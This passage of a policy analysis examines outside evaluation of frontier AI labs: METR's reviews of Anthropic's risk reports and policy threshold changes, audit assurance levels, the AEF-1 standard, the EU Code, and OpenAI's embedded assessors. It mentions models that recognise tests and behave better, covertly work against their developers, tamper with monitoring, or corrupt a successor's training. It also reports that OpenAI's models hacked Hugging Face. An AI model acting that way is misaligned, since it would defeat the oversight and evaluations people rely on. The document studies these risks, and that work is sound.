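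A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because research could go much faster and cause the same dangers without being fully automated. For example, AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about whether ruling out full automation was enough to make the risk low.

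METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. But it had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

This was a reasonable way to judge the risk in May, but the second piece of evidence became available only because Anthropic had already released the model. The reviewers would not have had it at a pre-release gate. They wrote that without outside evidence they would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical.

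### How the wording changed

In its version log, Anthropic (2026) lists four new versions of the policy between February and May. It gave more general reasons for the first in a separate announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Version | Change that matters here | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 3.0 | Complete rewrite, with regular Risk Reports | To build on what had worked and make decisions more transparent and accountable |
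| 2 April | 3.1 | Defined a doubling of progress more clearly | Readers had pointed out unclear wording |
| 29 April | 3.2 | Gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside reviews | None in the log |
| 26 May | 3.3 | Changed how Anthropic updates its assessment of individual models between reports | A refinement |

Before the rewrite, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research, which it had separated in March 2025. A model met the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not meet the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. Since then, only one research threshold, based on a doubling of progress, has appeared in the log.

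Anthropic can reasonably describe removing the lower threshold as a correction. It said that deciding whether a model matches an entry-level researcher had become more subjective than it would like. The company had also promised in 2025 to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model met the threshold, so removing the threshold did not excuse it from writing those reports.

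The less favourable reading is that Anthropic removed a limit just as its models were reaching it. By the standard for amending a clinical trial, the change came too late, because Anthropic already knew that Opus 4.6 had scored too high to rule out that it had reached the limit. The change meant that later models didn't have to pass a test they were more likely to fail, though it made no difference to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already cleared under the old policy. On balance, Anthropic loosened its policy, but it did so openly and accepted new reporting duties in exchange.

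The April clarification is easier to defend. Version 3.0 described the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic said readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, and that it meant the first. That reading fits the original words better, and Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance.

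The choice still made a large difference. The median respondent in the staff survey had reported a productivity gain of 100% (a doubling), which would have put Opus 4.6 at the threshold on the reading Anthropic rejected. Cotra calculated that the reading it chose required a gain several times larger. Since staff estimates of this kind are unreliable, the survey can't show that the model would have met even the easier version.

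Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the research threshold. The July wording, as Cotra summarises it, may have made the threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in two others. It is harder to meet when progress is measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, rather than against an average for 2018 to 2024. It is easier to meet when expected progress counts and when AI need only be a plausible cause. A company that wanted only to avoid meeting the threshold would have had little reason to include those last two provisions.

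In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to treat a model as over the threshold if it is obviously risky but technically falls short. He would prefer them to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count. If developers use their own judgment in both cases, the written criterion adds little, and outsiders can no longer use it to check the decision.

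### The August report: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in the February report. Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer useful because models scored too close to the maximum. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems.

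Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less certain in a private version that it gave to METR. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

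Anthropic's estimate agreed with a second calculation, unlike the Gujarat auditors' readings just under the limit. The problem was that the public report omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

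METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, evidence of low risk doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have issued that warning.

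### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based this judgment on a larger investigation it published the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

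*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR did see test scores for unreleased models, which no outsider could have included without such access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale.

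| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than those of other developers.

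The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. AP (2026) left out this restriction in its summary, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The restriction matters because the threshold concerns overall capabilities, and models may be improving more slowly at vague, long-running work, the kind staff described as a weakness in February.

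METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold may therefore depend on whether AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it.

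The main estimate is also too close to the limit to give a clear answer. If its confidence interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. The earlier rule for release decisions can be applied here. Let B be what the company gains by correctly treating the threshold as uncrossed, and H what is lost if it does so wrongly. At a 40% chance of having crossed, carrying on as before makes sense only if H is less than 1.5 times B. If crossing the threshold mainly requires a more thorough report, B is small, while missing a warning about runaway progress could be very harmful.

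A threshold of two also leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion unless the company fixes how to measure it. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 on the same data, depending on the method of analysis. Anthropic could name the index, the comparison period and the models to include before the next assessment. It could also state in advance that it will treat the threshold as crossed if an estimate's margin of error includes two.

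### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

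The reason is plausible, since the best evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show competitors how to do it. But the redactions hid much of what a reader would need to check the verdict. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

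METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and state which findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic therefore could not quietly edit the report to change its conclusion, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence it could not discuss.

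A body with legal authority could reduce this problem by reviewing the evidence privately. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second team of evaluators, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could also analyse the unredacted data before seeing METR's conclusions.

### Is METR too agreeable?

METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk assessment, with some disagreements, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and again in May and November 2026. An evaluator that keeps reaching the same conclusion as the company deserves the same suspicion as one that approves every system.

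Three agreements are weak evidence, however. If one system in ten is unsafe, the careful judge in the earlier example would approve three in a row about 76% of the time, so a judge that always approves is only about 1.3 times as likely to produce the same record.

The content of the reviews provides better evidence. METR told readers in February that Anthropic's argument did not support its conclusion, and in November that the company might already have crossed a line it claimed not to have crossed. METR also caught the miscounted survey answer, which tested METR much as a planted failure would have. This is only modest evidence of skill, because Anthropic had supplied the information that revealed the mistake. METR has also looked for faults directly. *Updates*, its list of publications, includes a three-week test in March in which a METR staff member found several new vulnerabilities in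 Anthropic's internal monitoring.

Some of METR's objections led Anthropic to make changes, or at least to promise them. METR wrote two versions of the May review because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and to add that the improvements to the model's tools would be "modest". METR (2026) explains that its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 also has two versions, one for the 11 February report and one for a 3 March revision. The changes were mostly to what Anthropic told the public, and no review led the company to withdraw a model.

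The August report addressed whether AI was accelerating research before fully automating it, which METR had criticised the February report for neglecting. But Anthropic had already included a doubling of progress in its policy in February, before METR began this review, so METR doesn't deserve all the credit. METR's clearest contribution was to reveal that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public, which outsiders would not have known without a reviewer who had read both versions of the August report.

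METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for money. Anthropic can decide not to invite it back, but METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In May, Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. It did not do so or redact anything, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The November reviews mention only a right to redact.

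Shared errors are harder to exclude, because METR's main estimate uses an index that Anthropic built and scores that Anthropic supplied. A mistake in either could mislead both organisations. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, a second team took its own samples from the chimney. METR could come closer to that by running a fixed set of its own tasks, including some that Anthropic had never seen, on successive unreleased models.

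### Checks inside the company

Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, and the company expanded the channels for doing so in early 2026. They can now also make informal inquiries before deciding whether to file a report. An internal review also covered the February Risk Report, and Anthropic shared it with METR.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had breached its own rules by completing one round of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of other tests, which could have made models look less capable. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The disclosure helps outsiders judge the company, but Anthropic itself found the breaches, assessed their importance and relaxed the rule.

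The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to appoint some of its directors, is further removed from the people who build the models. Since 29 April it has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and the company must brief it regularly. METR delivered its critical review of the February report two days before this change, but Anthropic has not said the two were connected.

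This prevents Anthropic from choosing a lenient reviewer without the Trust's consent. But Anthropic still proposes the candidates, and the Trust has to decide that a review is necessary. The Trust also depends on the company's briefings for much of what it knows. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

An automatic trigger would be stronger. The policy could require an outside review whenever an estimate comes as close to the limit as Anthropic's private estimate did in August, so that nobody inside the company has to decide whether to ask for a review.

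### The announcement on 10 November

In early November, Anthropic wrote in an S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the unredacted report, wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

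On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The July wording requires only an expected doubling, so Anthropic did not need to measure one first. Acting on a forecast is a sensible way to use an early warning, especially when the measurement is this uncertain. It also let the company declare the threshold met without saying that its August report had been wrong. Anthropic has not accepted METR's suggestion that it may already have crossed the threshold in July.

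## Rules for who counts as an independent AI evaluator

METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Whether METR still counts as independent depends on the definition. An association of evaluators has written a standard, a large group of researchers has proposed four levels of scrutiny, and the European Union has included outside evaluation in its code for AI developers.

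### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association whose members include METR. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, about 19 pages of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call AEF-1 the first set of standards for evaluating the most capable AI models.

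AEF-1 prohibits the developer from controlling the evaluator, financially or through its organisation, and prohibits payment that depends on the results. It also requires that evaluators be free to choose their own methods, measures and criteria for success, so that they don't just confirm tests the company has picked.

For many other conflicts of interest, the standard requires only disclosure. Evaluators have to report whether they depend financially on the developer and whether any of its competitors owns a stake in them. One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators should also state who carried out the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

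Disclosing conflicts of interest helps readers discount an evaluator's verdict, but they have to guess by how much. An evaluator with several serious conflicts could meet this part of the standard by listing them all.

Few organisations are known to have used AEF-1. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, links to three early adopters: Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. All three are founding members of the Forum, so they were applying their own association's standard.

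### Five conditions for evaluators inside companies

The Forum published the letter on 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded assessors. These are outside evaluators who work inside a developer and can see its non-public systems and records. More than 100 people initially signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 200.

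The letter sets five minimum conditions, which go further than AEF-1. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic met only some of them.

| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| No ownership by a developer, no other significant business with it, no reward that depends on the findings | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements | One organisation |
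| Open methods and findings, with redactions only for a limited time and for a few listed reasons | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report | Funding that did not come from Anthropic |
| The same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no free use of internal systems |

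The condition on redactions might have changed little in this case, because it still lets a company remove material to protect its intellectual property, and Anthropic gave a similar reason. The letter doesn't name anyone to settle disputes about whether a redaction is justified. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration and suggest that the auditor publicly confirm that the company's summary is fair.

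### Four levels of assurance

Independence does little good if the evaluator sees only what the developer wants to show. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much an auditor can verify without taking the company's word for it. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits and is another founding member of the Forum.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
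|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, records of computing power, staff interviews | Undisclosed training, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
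| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The later dates assume large investments, and the costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's work at Anthropic had several features of level 2 but less access to the models themselves.

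At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not fraud.

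Levels 3 and 4 address the surveillance court's problem of evidence missing from the file. One method is to account for all the computing power a company uses. If its disclosed models don't explain the total, the auditor knows something may be missing, even without knowing what it is. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This reduces the incentive for secrecy, but only for information the auditor knows to ask for.

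The requirements for independence also get stricter with each level. Level 1 requires little more than disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds accreditation, more than one source of income, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. The developer can pay the auditor at levels 1 and 2, but someone else must pay from level 3 up.

The independence rules are weakest where the auditor relies most on the company's statements. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is risky. Brundage and colleagues recognised the danger and wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

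Limits on income from a single client are hard to apply to AI. In other fields, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten equal clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed the rules would apply to only about five to 15 companies. An audit firm could meet the limit by taking on other work, but it would then be less specialised.

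### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it are presumed to meet the law, while others must show compliance another way. Meta and Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

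Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer must have independent external evaluators test a model before it goes on the market, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions.

The developer can skip the external test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met certain conditions. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no known differences that make it more dangerous. This exception should rarely apply to a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, which is where outside testing matters most. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and the earlier model may never have had an external test if it was on the market before the Code appeared.

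The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. The developer may then still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that would rather avoid outside testing therefore benefits if its search fails, though it must justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

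Evaluators must receive adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity and a version with few safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most risks with most methods. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office.

The Code also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

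The Code's three conditions for an adequately qualified evaluator are expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential information, none of which concerns independence from the developer. The AI Office is developing a scoring system that would cover both qualification and independence, and it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, states that an evaluator should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The office describes these requirements as its current views, which may change.

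Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The proposed scoring system does not cover these experts, according to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

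The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft rules for the Commission's own evaluations. The rules would give the Commission any access that a provider gives its employees, as well as access to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Commission could then re-test a random sample of models, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat re-measured a random sample of auditors' readings. Developers and their evaluators would know that the Commission might check their results.

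American states require less. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act largely follows it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from lawmakers and companies that would go further. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a White House agreement on independent assessments has a large gap because it doesn't settle who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if the government filled that gap with an accreditation rule.

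### Gaps in the checklist

Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critical essays about the Forum, objects that the AEF-1 question about employment covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation. It doesn't cover a recent job, a finished consulting contract or talks about a future position. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

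Bak-Coleman gives an example of each. The evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic worked on METR's assessment of the company, but the answer to the checklist question was still "No". A co-author of a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI. Someone who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to a METR report covering OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the previous job.

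These examples show that the checklist question is too narrow, but not that anyone changed a finding. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR disclosed them even though the question didn't require it. Another organisation could give the same truthful "No" and leave readers unaware of similar talks.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control the evaluator of an Anthropic model, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, raises a milder form of this problem. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but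 can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the remaining gaps with an invented family. Ann and Andy found an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He also fears that a harsh report would mean no further invitations, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

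The standard includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and an honest evaluator in Andy's position would have a lot to report. But the evaluator decides what is relevant, and people often fail to notice their own conflicts. Specific questions about relatives, donors, past work and job offers would fix much of this with little effort. An evaluator who starts talking to a developer about a job could also leave the team assessing that developer.

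Stricter rules exclude some of the few experts available. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialist non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI. They suggest letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit.

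Dependence on future access is harder to fix. Nearly every evaluator has this problem, so disclosing it wouldn't help readers choose whom to believe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the pressure to avoid findings that might end cooperation. In other industries, mandatory audits, standard contracts and regulators reduce that pressure.

### Evaluators' donors and shared background

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that the Forum's members as a group are too close to the industry. Many of them have received money from the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its donations and has long funded work on AI risk. Some of the movement's wealthy donors have also invested in AI companies, and staff move between those companies, the movement's charities and the evaluators.

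One of Bak-Coleman's examples is the head of Guidelight, an organisation that sets AI standards. He previously worked as an adviser at OpenAI, at a university centre with effective altruist funding and at a charity linked to the movement. Another is a METR board member who advised Transluce when it was founded. Bak-Coleman doubts that the public would trust a similar arrangement among oil or tobacco companies.

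After the essay, people involved with AEF-1 pointed him to the standard, which led to the second essay. He also expects some people to reply that donors have moved their investments into charitable funds and that former employees have sold their shares. These replies would weaken the claim that individuals profit from a lenient report, but they would not address his main concern, that outsiders have to be able to trust the whole arrangement.

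His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not how they affect verdicts. Donors with AI investments might want lenient reports, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe might want alarming ones. METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk is weaker evidence if the first influence dominated and stronger evidence if the second did. Calvert's model of advice shows that readers can correct for a known bias, but here they don't know the bias's direction.

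Evaluators who trained together and have the same donors may also look for the same dangers and miss the same ones, even without any financial pressure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most. Hiring a second evaluator from the same circle would do little to prevent this.

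Other sources of money have been hard to arrange. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls donations unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues find little evidence about which arrangement works best.

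### The developers' case for internal evaluation

Developers generally see outside evaluators as a supplement to their own. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body separate from the AI Evaluator Forum, describes a process in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Third parties "complement and support" both stages. According to the report, they can confirm results, add an independent method and supply missing expertise, but only "where appropriate".

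Internal teams know the system best. They can see the training data and test the model throughout development, whereas an outsider may have only a few weeks at the end. In Anthropic's auditing game, searching the training data was important for finding the model's hidden objective. Keeping evaluation inside the company also reduces the risk that someone will leak or steal a model. The EU Code partly reflects this argument by requiring internal tests as well as external ones.

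Access alone doesn't give outsiders the same knowledge as insiders. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. The AuditBench agent is an example, since some additional tools only distracted it.

However, a developer can share data with an outsider more easily than it can free its own employees from the company's interests. More internal expertise would not have made Anthropic more open in its August report about how close its estimate was to the threshold.

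The words "where appropriate" also let the developer decide when it needs a check. A better compromise is for internal teams to do most of the testing and for outsiders to choose a sample of the tests and repeat them. Level 2 audits would include this step, which would take outsiders much less work than repeating every test.

### Which biases the rules reach

The rules restrict payment and control of the report more effectively than they restrict the developer's choice of evaluator.

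| Source of bias | AEF-1 and the September letter | Four assurance levels | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Developer may pay at levels 1 and 2 | Scoring system in preparation |
| Past and future jobs | General duty to disclose conflicts | Waiting periods from level 2 | Scoring system in preparation |
| Control of the report | Evaluator has the final say, with limited redactions | Auditor confirms the public summary | Evaluator controls publication |
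| Choice of evaluator | Left to the developer | Independently selected teams at level 4 | Left to the developer, which must explain it |
| Withheld evidence | Same access as senior staff | Full access at level 3, checks for deception at level 4 | Adequate access, and the Commission can demand more |
| Shared errors | Several evaluators with different views | Teams with no shared dependencies at level 4 | One evaluator may be enough |

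The choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest and has no conflict of interest. Suppose five evaluators each pass 99% of safe systems but, because their methods differ, pass 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35% of unsafe ones. If evaluators are assigned at random, the average false-pass rate is 20%, the same as the careful judge's. If the developer always picks the most lenient one, the rate is 35%. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the chance that a system that passes is unsafe then rises from 2.2% to 3.8%.

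A developer may choose a lenient evaluator without intending to. It might prefer the evaluator that was easiest to work with last time, and an evaluator that finds fewer problems is usually easier to work with. If the developer has to explain its choice, as under the EU Code, it can truthfully cite that evaluator's experience.

Using several evaluators would help only if the developer couldn't choose all of them for their leniency. The AI Office could prevent that by naming one member of each team, or by drawing one at random from the evaluators that meet its future standard. It would also have to let that evaluator return for later models, so that the evaluator wouldn't lose access for writing a harsh report.

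## OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI chose four outside organisations to work inside the company as embedded assessors. OpenAI decides what each may see. They can publish findings, within limits, but apparently cannot stop a training run or a release. None had published results by 5 December.

### Why assessors moved inside

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, considers this too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons.

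Companies often use new models internally long before release, and a model with dangerous goals could do harm during that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which was also a problem for the alignment audits described earlier.

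In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Tests before release are still necessary because they cover the version the public will use, but a model can recognise a test even when the assessor works inside the company. Working inside the company helps mainly because the assessor can read records of training and everyday work, when the model had less reason to think anyone was testing it.

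Developers had already given outsiders some access of this kind. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has shared early versions of models with outside testers since GPT-4, and that some testers could read a model's written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, but it could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

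### The promise and the agreements

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the promise as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic.

Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and says it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as a training run. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Developers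 would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

OpenAI announced the four assessors on 16 November. It presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the agreement on independent assessments that Desai criticised for not settling who audits the auditors. Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's claim plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise, which went much further.

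| Assessor | What it assesses | What OpenAI said it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, test results, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour that its own tests may have missed | Samples of the run's saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records |
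| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs | Models whose internal activity it can analyse with its own software |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR may set its own priorities within the run, and it has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.

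Transluce and Apollo have described their terms in some detail. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and statements from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| Public reports | One | Two |
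| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Refused requests | May list every request for more access, whether OpenAI approved it, and how this affected the conclusions | May explain what it could not assess and how redactions limit its conclusions |
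| Special restriction | No published results about internal-only models | No published information from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

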